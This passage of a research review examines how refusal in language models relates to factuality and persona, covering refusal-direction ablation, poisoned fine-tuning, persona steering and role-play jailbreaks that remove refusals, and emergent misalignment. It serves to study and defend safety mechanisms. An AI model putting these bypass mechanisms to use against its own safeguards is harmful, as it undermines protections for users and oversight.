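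Removing refusal also seems to leave knowledge intact. Arditi and colleagues found that projecting out the refusal direction barely changed scores on knowledge tests, which should have fallen if factual recall needed that direction. General damage to the model could readily explain the results of O'Brien and colleagues, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not include the control that would rule it out, so neither set of results is good evidence of a shared representation.

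### Protecting refusal during fine-tuning

Mahmoud and colleagues also tried to separate the two signals. They trained an SAE on the outputs of the attention heads, then used a gradient-based score to find the latents that contributed most to refusing about 200 harmful prompts and those that contributed most to wrong answers on a commonsense test. After discarding any latents that appeared in both groups, they used the remaining refusal latents to define a refusal subspace. While fine-tuning the model on commonsense questions, they removed from each update the part that lay in this subspace:

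g⊥ = g − Π(g)

Here g is the gradient, which gives the direction of the update, and Π(g) is its projection onto the refusal subspace. For example, if the subspace were the first axis, an update of (3, 4) would become (0, 4). The model can still learn from the training data, but not by changing what the protected latents represent.

They tested this on commonsense data and on a "poisoned" version with added harmful requests and harmful replies, equal to 10 per cent of the original data. The table compares the method with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning in Llama-3-8B. The first column shows average accuracy on seven tests, mostly of commonsense reasoning, and the last shows the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model ranked the true answer first.

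| Training | Average accuracy | AdvBench attacks | StrongREJECT attacks | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 34.8% |
| Ordinary data, LoRA | 76.4% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 33.2% |
| Ordinary data, refusal protected | 75.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 36.5% |
| Poisoned data, LoRA | 75.4% | 55.2% | 57.5% | 34.0% |
| Poisoned data, refusal protected | 73.6% | 4.0% | 1.9% | 37.8% |

The researchers ran a good control here by repeating the training while protecting 100 random latents per layer. After training on poisoned data, the model gave harmful replies to 40 per cent of AdvBench requests and 23 per cent of StrongREJECT requests, so the benefit depends on which latents they protect. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, with harmful reply rates of 0 and 3.5 per cent when they protected refusal latents and 12.9 and 34.8 per cent when they protected random ones. However, the paper's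 headline accuracy gain of about 19 points over another form of fine-tuning, without LoRA, is too high, because the individual scores in its table imply a gain of about 6.

With the remedy, a model can keep its refusals while learning a new task, with no loss of truthfulness. The original problem was different: steering a model towards truth removed its refusals. The experiments did not test whether the protected model still refuses when steered this way. Ordinary fine-tuning does not show the original trade-off either, because LoRA training on commonsense data made Llama slightly less safe and slightly less truthful at the same time. The results count against the strictest version of the claim that factuality and safety share a single mechanism, but they leave open why steering towards truth removed refusals.

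### Training a model to hallucinate

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found signs that training a model to hallucinate makes it less safe. If truthfulness and safety competed, this training should leave the model at least as safe as before. They fine-tuned three chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on data that induced either hallucination or sycophancy, then tested them on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. After training on hallucination, 61 to 91 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 8 to 48 per cent after training on sycophancy.

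They then repeated the training with preventative steering, adding the hallucination persona vector to the activations throughout and removing it before testing. The vector already supplies the trait, so the weights need to change less to produce it. At the highest steering strength, the attack success rate fell from 61 to 22 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, from 72 to 4 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 91 to 6 per cent in Qwen2.5-14B. Scores for coherence and general knowledge hardly changed, so general damage to the model does not explain the recovery. The same procedure with the sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and their direction varied between safety tests.

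Most of the recovery in refusals happened at low strengths, where the models still scored above 96 per cent for hallucination, almost as high as before. We would not expect this if a single mechanism controlled both behaviours. The evidence is preliminary because each result comes from one training run. The recovery was also incomplete on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests with similar wording, where the Qwen models still complied with roughly 25 to 43 per cent of unsafe requests. In Llama, attacks became more successful again at the highest strengths.

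The two studies probably use "hallucination direction" to mean different things. Mahmoud and colleagues derived theirs from wrong answers to trick questions, while Tang and colleagues used the standard persona vector. A model prompted to suppress hallucination will often respond that it does not know, so this vector may partly represent the tendency to answer at all. In that case, factuality and safety may be linked because both can involve declining to answer.

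### Refusing from ignorance and refusing harm

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two reasons for declining directly. They wrote sets of four requests that share a topic and a form of words. In one of their examples, the user asks how to find a phone number:

| | Should decline | Should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A character in a novel | The Library of Congress |
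| Safety | A named resident of the user's building | The building's management office |

They tested 269 such sets on six models: Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and a version of each that they had fine-tuned to decline first unanswerable questions and then harmful ones. They kept the 213 sets on which all six models declined and answered as intended. This ensures that the activations come from real refusals, but it also removes the cases where a model declines only one of the two kinds of question, such as when it withholds the neighbour's number but invents one for the character.

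For each reason, the researchers took the difference between the mean activations at the end of the prompt for requests that the models declined and for matching requests that they answered. The cosine between the resulting knowledge and safety directions peaked at 0.79 in Llama and Qwen and 0.71 in Gemma. In the fine-tuned versions, the peak was slightly lower, between 0.70 and 0.75, so training a model on both kinds of refusal does not explain the similarity. The peaks occurred a quarter to halfway through the network, and the cosine stayed high in later layers.

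Chance cannot produce cosines this large, but the design of the requests might contribute to them. In the example, the two requests that the model should decline concern an individual, and the two it should answer concern an institution. The instructions for writing the answerable requests favoured public institutions, so the two directions may share a contrast between individuals and institutions as well as a tendency to decline. Son and colleagues ruled out the simpler explanation that similar wording made the activations alike by showing that the answerable requests resembled each other even more closely, but this check does not address the contrast between individuals and institutions. A second collection of 125 sets, based on XSTest, is more reassuring because in a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, it gave a cosine of 0.76, close to the 0.78 for the original requests.

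Independent work with different requests supports the same conclusion. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) computed separate directions for declining ambiguous questions, questions beyond the model's knowledge and harmful requests. Their knowledge pairs differ only in a name. For example, one question asks who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*, and the other asks the same about an invented title. In Qwen3-4B, steering along the direction for one reason also changed how often the model declined for the others, while random vectors had no effect. Directions computed from unrelated sets of requests consistently changed behaviour less than those from closely matched pairs, probably because they mixed in other differences between the sets.

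### What the cosine already implies

Son and colleagues then split the knowledge and safety directions each into a common part and a specific part. They defined the common direction as the bisector, which points midway between the two. The projection of each direction onto the bisector was between 0.92 and 0.95, leaving a specific part of length 0.32 to 0.39. They interpreted this as showing that most of each direction is shared, but both figures follow from the cosine between the two directions and add no information beyond it.

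Let a and b be unit vectors with cosine c. Their sum has length √(2 + 2c), so the projection of a onto the bisector is

a·(a + b) / √(2 + 2c) = (1 + c) / √(2 + 2c) = √((1 + c)/2).

The remainder has length √((1 − c)/2), where c is the cosine. The lowest cosine, 0.699, gives a projection of 0.92 and a remainder of 0.39, and the highest, 0.794, gives 0.95 and 0.32. The reported ranges therefore follow from the cosines and add no new information about the models.

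Projecting the two directions onto their bisector also makes their overlap look larger than it is. Even perpendicular directions, which have no overlap, would each have a projection of √½, or about 0.71, onto their bisector. A more natural measure is the fraction of one direction's squared length that lies along the other, which is c², where c is the cosine of the angle between them. For these models, it ranges from 49 to 63 per cent.

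In a separate test, a probe trained to distinguish all refusals from all answered requests had an AUROC about 0.45 higher than the same probe trained on shuffled labels. For a probe trained to distinguish knowledge refusals from safety refusals, the difference was only about 0.11. At the end of the prompt, probes can evidently detect whether the model will refuse much more easily than why, although the contrast between individuals and institutions could again be raising the first probe's score.

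### Unequal transfer

A cosine is the same in both directions, but a probe trained on one kind of refusal need not work equally well on the other. Son and colleagues trained probes to separate one kind of refusal from its matching answered requests, then tested them on both kinds. The table gives the range of accuracy across the six models:

| Probe trained on | Tested on knowledge refusals | Tested on safety refusals |
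|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusals | 0.95–0.96 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Safety refusals | 0.80–0.86 | 0.82–0.86 |

The researchers conclude that safety refusals rely more on the shared component, while knowledge refusals rely more on a component specific to them. The pattern also appeared in two newer models, in the XSTest-based requests and in models trained on the two kinds of refusal in the opposite order, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

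Part of the gap arises because safety refusals are harder to classify, even for a probe trained on them. On the knowledge test, the safety-trained probe scores 0.09 to 0.16 lower than the knowledge-trained probe. On the safety test, the knowledge-trained probe scores 0.20 to 0.27 lower than the safety-trained probe. Adjusting for difficulty therefore narrows the gap but does not close it.

Accuracy also depends on the threshold above which a probe labels something a refusal. Suppose a probe trained on knowledge refusals has a threshold of 5, and safety refusals score 4 while their matching answerable requests score 2. The probe ranks every pair correctly but labels them all answerable, so its accuracy is only 50%. Knowledge refusals might score higher because an invented name stands out. If so, the probe could have found the shared direction and still have an accuracy close to 0.6. AUROC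 doesn't depend on the threshold, so it would show whether this happened.

### Where the reasons diverge

The two kinds of refusal seem to separate late in the network. Son and colleagues took the part of the final-layer knowledge direction that is perpendicular to the common direction, and tracked how far each kind of refusal moved along it. Both stayed near zero through most layers, but at the end knowledge refusals became positive and safety refusals became negative.

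The opposite signs at the final layer are guaranteed, because for any two unit vectors a and b, the remainders after projection onto the bisector are (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2. The lateness of the separation does need explaining. Using the final layer as the reference favours a late separation, but the separation remained concentrated in later layers when the researchers took the reference from earlier ones. Some of it may still reflect scale, because they tracked the differences without normalising them, and activations usually grow longer with depth.

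The words associated with these directions show most clearly what diverges. Son and colleagues used the logit lens to convert final-layer directions into scores for vocabulary tokens. In the fine-tuned Llama model, the common direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The direction separating the two kinds of refusal had "presently" and "based" at one end and "illegal" and "privacy" at the other. They call this pattern commit-then-specify, meaning that the model first commits to refusing and later specifies the grounds.

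Removing the ten attention heads that contributed most to the knowledge-specific direction weakened that signal more than removing random heads did. This effect was measured on the activations, not on the model's replies.

### Do the directions change behaviour?

Son and colleagues also added each direction to the activations for requests that the models normally answer. Adding either direction made the fine-tuned Llama refuse many more of these requests, including those matched to the other kind of refusal. The effect was moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma. They used random vectors as a control. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot" or "unfortunately", which will miss some partial refusals. Adding only the specific part of a direction changed the reason given from uncertainty to safety, or the reverse, but the evidence for this is a single matched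 pair of requests.

Together with the results of Itai and colleagues, this supports the idea that declining to answer has a shared component, plus components specific to each reason for declining. Declining is only one aspect of factuality. None of these experiments tested whether the directions affect recall of facts or the model's representation of truth, and a model can correctly decline a question without recalling facts or representing truth.

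Projection experiments suggest that refusals depend only partly on the shared component. Joad and colleagues found that projecting out a direction derived from safety refusals removed more of those refusals than of refusals for other reasons, such as incomplete requests. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found a sharper difference in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding or projecting out one direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests. But when an instruction told the model to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fusion, even five-dimensional subspaces did not reliably control its refusals. In that case, the model may be following an instruction more than judging what it knows or what is safe. The result rules out a single direction behind every refusal, but the link between refusals due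 to ignorance and refusals of harmful requests has not yet been tested in the same way.

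## Does refusal depend on persona?

Lu and colleagues reduced harmful replies by keeping models close to their default character, which suggests that refusal depends partly on the character a model is playing. Zhong and Li looked for this dependence inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered each model towards a compliant persona so that it refused fewer harmful requests, then tried to restore the refusals by either adding the refusal direction or removing the persona.

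### Two nearly perpendicular directions

To find the compliant direction, Zhong and Li wrote eight instructions telling the model to answer questions in full and eight telling it to withhold information. They took the difference in mean activations between the two sets at the last token of the prompt, and found the refusal direction at the same position. At layer 20, the cosine between the compliant and refusal directions was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so the two are only weakly opposed.

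The researchers added the persona at layer 20 in every steered run. The table shows the share of 313 harmful requests that each model refused:

| Intervention | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona and early refusal direction (layer 14) added | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Persona and late refusal direction (layer 22) added | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Persona added, then projected out at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
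| Persona added, then projected out at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona added, then projected out at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Persona added, random direction projected out at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

In Llama, the persona nearly eliminated refusals, and projecting out the persona direction restored most of them. Projecting out a random direction had no effect. The same pattern was less clear in Qwen, because it refused only 69 per cent of the requests without the persona, and the persona removed just over half of those refusals.

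Zhong and Li conclude that the persona interferes with expressing refusal, not with computing it. In their account, a model detects harm, forms a refusal signal, and then turns the signal into a reply. If the persona had stopped the signal from forming, supplying it at layer 14 should have restored refusals, but it did not. Supplying it at layer 22 did, at least partly. Projecting out the persona at layer 22 provides better evidence, because this restored refusals without adding any refusal signal, so whatever Llama needed to refuse must have survived until then.

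### What the design settles in advance

This result partly reflects the choice to steer at layer 20. Steering there cannot change what earlier layers compute while the model reads the prompt, so it could not have interfered with an early refusal signal. The experiment shows that changing the persona at a late layer is enough to stop a refusal, but not that personas normally act at late layers.

The result at layer 20 says even less about where the persona acts, because the projection cancels the steering at the very layer where the researchers applied it. If v is the persona direction with length one, then

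(h + αv) − ((h + αv)·v)v = h − (h·v)v.

The projection removes the added vector, so the 96.8 per cent figure comes from a model with no added persona. It does show that Llama can refuse without its ordinary component along this direction at layer 20. Zhong and Li also projected out the persona at layer 18, which left Llama's refusals at 1.9 per cent, but that projection could not have undone the steering because the steering happens after layer 18.

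The result at layer 22 is more informative because two more layers had processed the persona by then and the random control used the same layer. By layer 24, projecting out the persona restored only about half of Llama's refusals and few of Qwen's, so the persona's effect had apparently spread to other directions.

The failure of the early refusal direction is weak evidence, because adding it seems to have disrupted Llama. Llama refused 85.9 per cent of requests when Zhong and Li projected out the persona at layer 22, but only 31.9 per cent when they also added the refusal direction at layer 14. When they added the direction without projecting out the persona, the classifier Llama Guard labelled 98.1 per cent of the replies unsafe, but a second judge found almost no harmful information in them. Zhong and Li acknowledge that early addition may cause a separate failure, and they base their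 main claim on projecting out the persona.

They also did not steer with a random vector of the same size. The projection results cannot replace this control, because projecting out a random vector might undo that vector's effects too. So it is unclear how much of the drop in refusals any large disturbance at layer 20 would have caused.

The researchers classed 56 per cent of steered Llama's replies as "degenerate", meaning that they neither used a refusal phrase nor registered as harmful. This class included 25.9 per cent of Qwen's replies before any steering, so it probably contains harmless answers and unusually worded refusals as well as incoherent replies. Steered Llama answered all 50 harmless test questions coherently, which counts against general damage to the model.

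### Does the persona just subtract from refusal?

Zhong and Li argue that their low cosines rule out direct cancellation, in which the persona vector subtracts from the refusal component. However, the amount subtracted depends on the vector's length as well as its angle. Llama's original persona vector had a length of 4.94 at layer 20. If the added vector was three times as long, it lowered the refusal component by about 3 × 4.94 × 0.18 = 2.7. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model's refusal direction, before being scaled to length one, grew in length from 2.5 at layer 8 to 7.7 at layer 24. The subtraction could therefore cover a third or more of the usual gap between harmful and harmless requests. This estimate is rough because Zhong and Li scaled their steering vector to the length of a different vector and the two studies used different prompts.

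Qwen's results fit cancellation fairly well. Its persona opposes refusal more strongly than Llama's, and adding the refusal direction at layer 22 brought refusals back to their original level. In Llama, the same addition restored fewer than half of the lost refusals. It did not make either model refuse harmless questions, so it was not simply forcing refusals.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), the cosine similarity between other steering vectors and the refusal direction also predicted their effect on jailbreaks. The sycophancy vector, for example, pointed away from refusal and made attacks more successful. But overlap may not explain the whole effect, since *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that removing the refusal direction from a steering vector does not fully restore safety. Its method instead learns a different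 direction to remove, to preserve both refusals and the intended effect of the steering.

Results for role-play are harder to explain by cancellation alone. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared the refusal direction with the direction that role-play prompts add to a model's activations. The two were opposed in models that are not transformers, but aligned in the residual stream of the transformers tested. Role-play attacks still succeeded 86 per cent of the time on Mistral-7B, a transformer. Strengthening refusal and suppressing the persona together reduced this to 51 per cent. On Falcon-Mamba, which is not a transformer, attacks succeeded 38 per cent of the time when the researchers only strengthened refusal, and 17.5 per cent when they also suppressed the persona. Strengthening refusal therefore did not fully offset the persona's effect.

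### Is "compliant" a persona?

Compliance is an odd choice of persona for this question. Three of the eight instructions for withholding information tell the model to refuse, so the direction may represent a decision to answer or withhold more than a character. *Steering Externalities* found that steering models towards compliance, without assigning them a character, also suppressed refusals and made the models' internal representations of harmful requests more like those of harmless ones.

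The compliant direction is mostly distinct from the default assistant persona. Its cosine with the Assistant Axis was 0.10 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. The refusal direction pointed slightly away from the axis in both models, with cosines of −0.12 and −0.06. If this also holds in the larger models that Lu and colleagues studied, their capping method probably did not work by adding refusal directly.

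Experiments with assigned characters are a better test of whether persona matters. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a model prompted with an evil persona complied with none of the most harmful requests. Steering raised its compliance to 95 per cent, but the same steering raised the default assistant's compliance to only 45 per cent. The paper attributes the loss of refusals to the change of persona. However, the assistant's ratings for evil stayed at the bottom of the scale, so the model did not need to become visibly evil to comply.

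Prompted role-play also avoids having to choose a layer in advance. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) compared harmful requests with closely matched harmless ones, with and without role-play. When role-play removed a refusal, the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests stayed strong at the request but weakened at the tokens that introduce the reply. Reversing selected internal changes restored refusals, so those changes helped cause the model to comply.

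This supports the view that a model can recognise harm without refusing, as Zhao and colleagues found for other jailbreaks. But it does not quite match Zhong and Li's account, in which the refusal signal forms normally and the persona blocks it at the end, because in role-play the signal associated with refusal was already weaker when the reply began. Prompted personas may therefore act earlier than the steering experiment suggests.

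The role-play prompts also contained a scenario and instructions about the output. The effect of each part depended on the others, so one that did little alone could matter a great deal in combination. The effect of persona is also hard to isolate in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026). Either of two personas sharply reduced refusals in simulated psychology experiments, but the study could not show whether their traits mattered or whether any assigned identity would have had the same effect.

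### Prompted and steered personas

Li and colleagues tested whether a persona has the same effect on refusal however the model acquires it. They used 24 personas built from the Big Five personality traits, plus a neutral one. They assigned each persona through a system prompt or by steering, then measured how often the model gave unsafe replies to about 380 harmful requests.

For prompted personas, the ranking from safest to most dangerous was similar across four models, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.96. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced more unsafe replies than prompting, with averages of 61.8 and 17.3 per cent, and changed the ranking. A persona high in both conscientiousness and agreeableness was among the safest when prompted, with 3.7 per cent of replies unsafe, but the most dangerous when steered, at 81.8 per cent.

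The other models were more vulnerable to prompting than to steering. Gemma-3-27B gave unsafe replies 31.6 per cent of the time with prompted personas and 10.8 per cent with steered ones. Li and colleagues suggest that Gemma's safety mechanisms resist steering. A simpler explanation is that the steering was too weak. They used vectors of the same length in every model and matched the steering strength to prompting only in Llama. Gemma's rate of unsafe replies was between 9.5 and 11.7 per cent for every steered persona, close to the 10.7 per cent for the neutral prompt.

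The single-trait results for Llama give the clearest view of how traits align with refusal. The cosines in this table are averages over layers 8 to 24, and the percentages are rates of unsafe replies:

| Trait | Cosine with refusal | Prompted: high | Prompted: low | Steered: high | Steered: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | −0.16 | 5.4% | 41.4% | 77.2% | 29.5% |
| Agreeableness | −0.11 | 2.7% | 11.3% | 72.3% | 45.3% |
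| Openness | −0.09 | 10.5% | 10.8% | 81.0% | 40.7% |
| Extraversion | −0.03 | 5.6% | 20.9% | 48.0% | 62.5% |
| Neuroticism | +0.08 | 31.3% | 5.9% | 8.7% | 62.5% |

Steering towards a low level of a trait uses the same vector as steering towards a high level, with the opposite sign. If overlap with refusal were all that mattered, steering towards low conscientiousness should have made Llama safer. But the rate of unsafe replies rose from 3.3 per cent with the neutral prompt to 29.5 per cent, and nine of the ten steering directions raised it to at least 29.5 per cent. Much of the increase therefore seems to come from disturbing the model in any direction, but none of the study's three main controls tested this by steering with a random vector.

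The difference between the two signs is more informative because it removes any effect they share. High conscientiousness was 47.7 points more dangerous than low conscientiousness, while high neuroticism was 53.8 points safer than low neuroticism. The five traits rank in almost the same order by this difference as by cosine. A trait's alignment with refusal seems to explain which direction of steering is worse, but not why nearly every form of steering weakened Llama's refusals.

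Prompting probably gives a different ranking because the model responds to the meaning of the description. A character described as "careless" and "negligent" might ignore rules that a conscientious one would follow. Li and colleagues computed the steering vectors from 200 pairs of sentences expressing high and low levels of each trait, so a vector for conscientiousness could also encourage thoroughness, which makes a model more helpful with harmful requests too.

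The model's activations support the idea that prompting and steering work differently. Prompts with and without example dialogues produced similar activations, with average cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.92, but the cosine similarity between prompted and steered activations fell below 0.2 at some late layers. Some of these comparisons used stronger steering, which may have widened the gap.

A difference in how strongly steering and prompting express the persona does not fully explain the reversal for the conscientious, agreeable persona. Li and colleagues had a judge rate how strongly the model expressed several personas in replies to harmless prompts. The steering strength they had originally used matched prompting most closely overall. The reversal also appeared in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, which gave unsafe replies 60 per cent of the time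 when steered towards the persona. It did not appear in QwQ-32B, another reasoning model.

The evidence that steering inverts the whole ranking is weaker. Across the 24 personas in Llama, the rank correlation between prompting and steering was −0.37, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.074). In Gemma it was +0.24. A correlation of −0.90 at low steering strengths comes from only five personas. The data for combined traits may also contain an error, because two personas with different profiles, the "calm manipulator" and "psychopathy", have identical steered scores in all four models. The most cautious conclusion is that a persona's safety under prompting does not predict its safety under steering.

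### Adopting an identity without its values

A model can also take on a character's identity while keeping most of its own values. Berczi, Kim and colleagues measured this with Personascope, a set of behavioural tests released in June 2026. It gives two scores, each from 0 to 1. Persona-adoption depth measures how consistently a model claims to be the character and maintains that claim under pressure. Value drift combines refusals, other measures of misaligned behaviour and one test of claimed knowledge.

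The researchers tested Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Marie Curie on GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B. Most combinations of model, character and method produced more adoption than value drift. GPT-4.1 always introduced itself as Voldemort, for example, but its other behaviour depended on how it had acquired the persona:

| How GPT-4.1 acquired the persona | Adoption depth | Value drift |
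|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning that tied the persona to a trigger | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| The sentence "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| A system prompt that also told it to stay in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The last two rows help answer the question that *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* left open. Given only Voldemort's name, the model adopted the identity deeply, but its values shifted much more when the prompt also told it to answer as he would. Three other prompts with a similar instruction produced value drift of 0.56 to 0.66. At least for this character, the model adopted the assigned identity without adopting all of its values.

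Two personas that other people had found or created showed an even clearer split between adopting a persona and complying with harmful requests. Models adopted the first, Thor, during the UK AI Security Institute's research on emergent misalignment. The model identified itself as Thor in all eight samples but refused all 40 harmful requests. Spiral, a mystical persona associated with GPT-4o, scored 0.81 for adoption and also refused all 40. Claude mostly did not adopt the main set of personas, scoring only 0.35 for Voldemort under a system prompt that produced a score of 0.96 in Llama.

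No combination showed high value drift with low adoption. However, Berczi and colleagues gave a persona to every model they tested except three baselines, so their results don't rule out values changing without a change of identity. Arditi and colleagues made models comply with harmful requests by removing the refusal direction, without assigning a persona. A model altered this way could plausibly score high on value drift and low on adoption.

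The scores are also uncertain. Most combinations used only eight samples per test, and GPT-4.1 judged replies from all the models, including its own. A second judge gave similar scores for the four main versions of Voldemort. Question wording affected the scores more than the choice of judge did. On one test of the version with a trigger, a leading question gave a score of 0.80 and an open question gave 0. Value drift also mainly measures movement towards harm, so a benevolent character such as Marie Curie would score close to zero even if the model had fully adopted her values.

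In one long conversation, a model playing Voldemort refused a request about dangerous chemicals at the third turn but gave advice on suppressing the press by the ninth. Its refusals may have weakened as the conversation went on, or it may just have treated the second request as less dangerous.

### What "separate" can mean

Persona and refusal are distinct, since their directions differ and a model can claim to be Voldemort and still refuse. But changing a model's persona may also change its refusals. In Llama, a direction with only a small component against refusal was enough to remove nearly all refusals.

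The evidence fits two of the possible relationships between mechanisms. Persona and refusal may be distinct, with persona affecting a later stage of refusal. They may also share a component, such as a general tendency to answer or withhold, which the compliant persona would change directly. To tell these apart, researchers would need to remove that tendency from a persona vector and test whether what remains still affects refusals. They would also need to change the refusal direction and measure the model's persona, since Zhong and Li measured only the effect of persona on refusal.

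## Does taking on a persona change what a model represents as true?

A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 may say that light waves travel through the luminiferous aether, which physicists have since rejected. The persona may change only what the model says, while the model still represents the claim as false. Alternatively, truthfulness may be a property of the persona, and the model would then represent Darwin's mistaken beliefs as true. In that case, it would be hard to change a model's persona without also changing its factuality.

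### Truthfulness as a property of the speaker

Language models learn to distinguish true statements from false ones to some extent, even though their pretraining text isn't labelled as either. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that they do this by modelling who is speaking. Accurate sources tend to resemble each other, for example in formality or in the facts they agree on. A model that infers what kind of source wrote a text can better predict how the text continues. On this account, the features that accurate sources share form a "truthful persona", which the model can apply to subjects it has never seen those sources discuss.

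If taking on a persona changes what a model represents as true, the model's activations should predict whether an answer will be truthful before the model gives it. Joshi and colleagues trained probes on the activations of the chat model Alpaca as it read TruthfulQA questions. The best probe predicted the truthfulness of the coming answer with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of about 65 per cent, slightly better than guessing. The probe may partly detect which questions are hard, since many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption.

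Their fine-tuning results are stronger. They trained Alpaca on truthful or untruthful answers, then tested it on factually unrelated questions. As a control, they trained it on two ordinary question-answering datasets, one of which was TriviaQA. The table shows the share of truthful answers:

| Training | TruthfulQA (automatic judge) | TruthfulQA (human judges) | Other misconceptions (human judges) |
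|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| Truthful answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |

The training questions contained no facts that would help with the test questions, so the model must have learned something more general. It may have learned a truthful persona, or just a habit that suits the test, such as answering "no", which is often correct in TruthfulQA. The last column supports the habit explanation to some extent. On misconceptions from a different dataset, truthful training produced a gain of only 5 points, which is within the margin of error, although the effect of untruthful training did carry over.

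Joshi and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, applying an operator to 3 and 2 might correctly give 5 and incorrectly give 1. Each equation began with a token naming its source. When some sources were reliable on nearly every operator, the model generalized a source's reliability to operators it had never seen that source use. When each source was reliable on different operators, the model showed no clear pattern.

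Probes of what the network had computed just before answering recovered the true answer 92 to 100 per cent of the time and the false answer 79 to 96 per cent, whether the source was reliable or not. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached at most 48 per cent. The network apparently worked out both answers and used the source to choose between them. A persona could therefore change whether a model answers truthfully while the model still represents the true answer, although a large model may not work like a four-layer network choosing between two answers that are equally easy to compute.

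### Playing historical figures

Sturgeon and colleagues tested this question in Llama 3.3 70B with ten historical people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five generic characters, such as a Renaissance adviser. For each persona, they compared 120 false claims that the person would have believed with 120 false claims on matched topics that the person would have rejected. Both sets are false today, so if the truth reading rises only for the believed claims, the persona is probably responsible.

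The researchers gave the model each persona in four ways: a system prompt, biographical examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers, and a longer procedure called Open Character Training. In that procedure, developers write a description of the character's voice and worldview, train the model to prefer in-character responses to its own out-of-character ones, and then fine-tune it on the character's descriptions of itself. For comparison, the researchers also produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning the model on bad medical advice.

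They trained truth probes on the statements that Marks and Tegmark had collected, and rescaled each probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1:

calibrated score = (s − m_false) / (m_true − m_false)

Suppose false statements average −2 and true ones average 3. A claim that scores −1 then has a calibrated score of 0.2. If training raises its score to −0.5 without changing the averages, the calibrated score becomes 0.3, a lift of 0.1.

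To measure behaviour, the researchers presented a false claim as the model's own statement and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A judge model recorded whether the tested model maintained the claim. In a separate test, the model answered a question whose answer depended on the claim, and the judge recorded whether the model reasoned as if the claim were true.

| Intervention | Lift towards true | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
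|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning barely changed the probe's scores, even though the model claimed the assigned identity in 98 per cent of its answers. Claims the persona would have believed scored 0.43 after fine-tuning, which implies a score of about 0.38 before it. The probe therefore already scored these plausible-sounding errors some way above ordinary falsehoods. Even after fine-tuning, they scored well below claims that were true both in the persona's time and now, which scored 0.86.

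Prompting also left the claims on the false side. It lowered the scores of both true and false statements, but least for false claims the persona would have believed. Biographical examples had a similar effect, though they are a weaker test because the model took on the intended identity only about half the time, even with 32 examples.

The lifts in the table for persona fine-tuning and character training are not directly comparable because they measure different things. The 0.05 for persona fine-tuning is how much the score of the believed claims rose, while the 0.12 for character training is how much more the believed claims rose than the matched ones. The 0.12 also comes from layer 30, although Sturgeon and colleagues found that a probe trained on plain text could not tell true from false statements in chat format at layers 24 to 30. At layer 56, where the probe did work in chat format,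 the figure for character training was 0.20, while persona fine-tuning showed almost no effect on the same measure.

The average rise of 0.28 under emergent misalignment covers only denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people who committed them. The average across all 13 kinds of statement tested was about 0.11, and ordinary factual falsehoods rose by only 0.01. Emergent misalignment therefore did not make the model treat falsehoods in general as true. Many of the claims that moved most, such as the claim that Stalin was a great leader, also mix fact with moral judgement.

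The amount of training does not explain why emergent misalignment had a larger effect than persona fine-tuning. The researchers trained the model to play Ada Lovelace with the same settings and number of examples, about 7,000, that they used for bad medical advice. The believed claims rose by 0.17, compared with 0.44 for the atrocity claims in the misaligned model. The Lovelace model defended 3 per cent of its claims, while the misaligned model defended 46 per cent. This control covers only one character, and the increase was more than three times the 0.05 from the shorter persona training.

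### Why the probes had to be retrained

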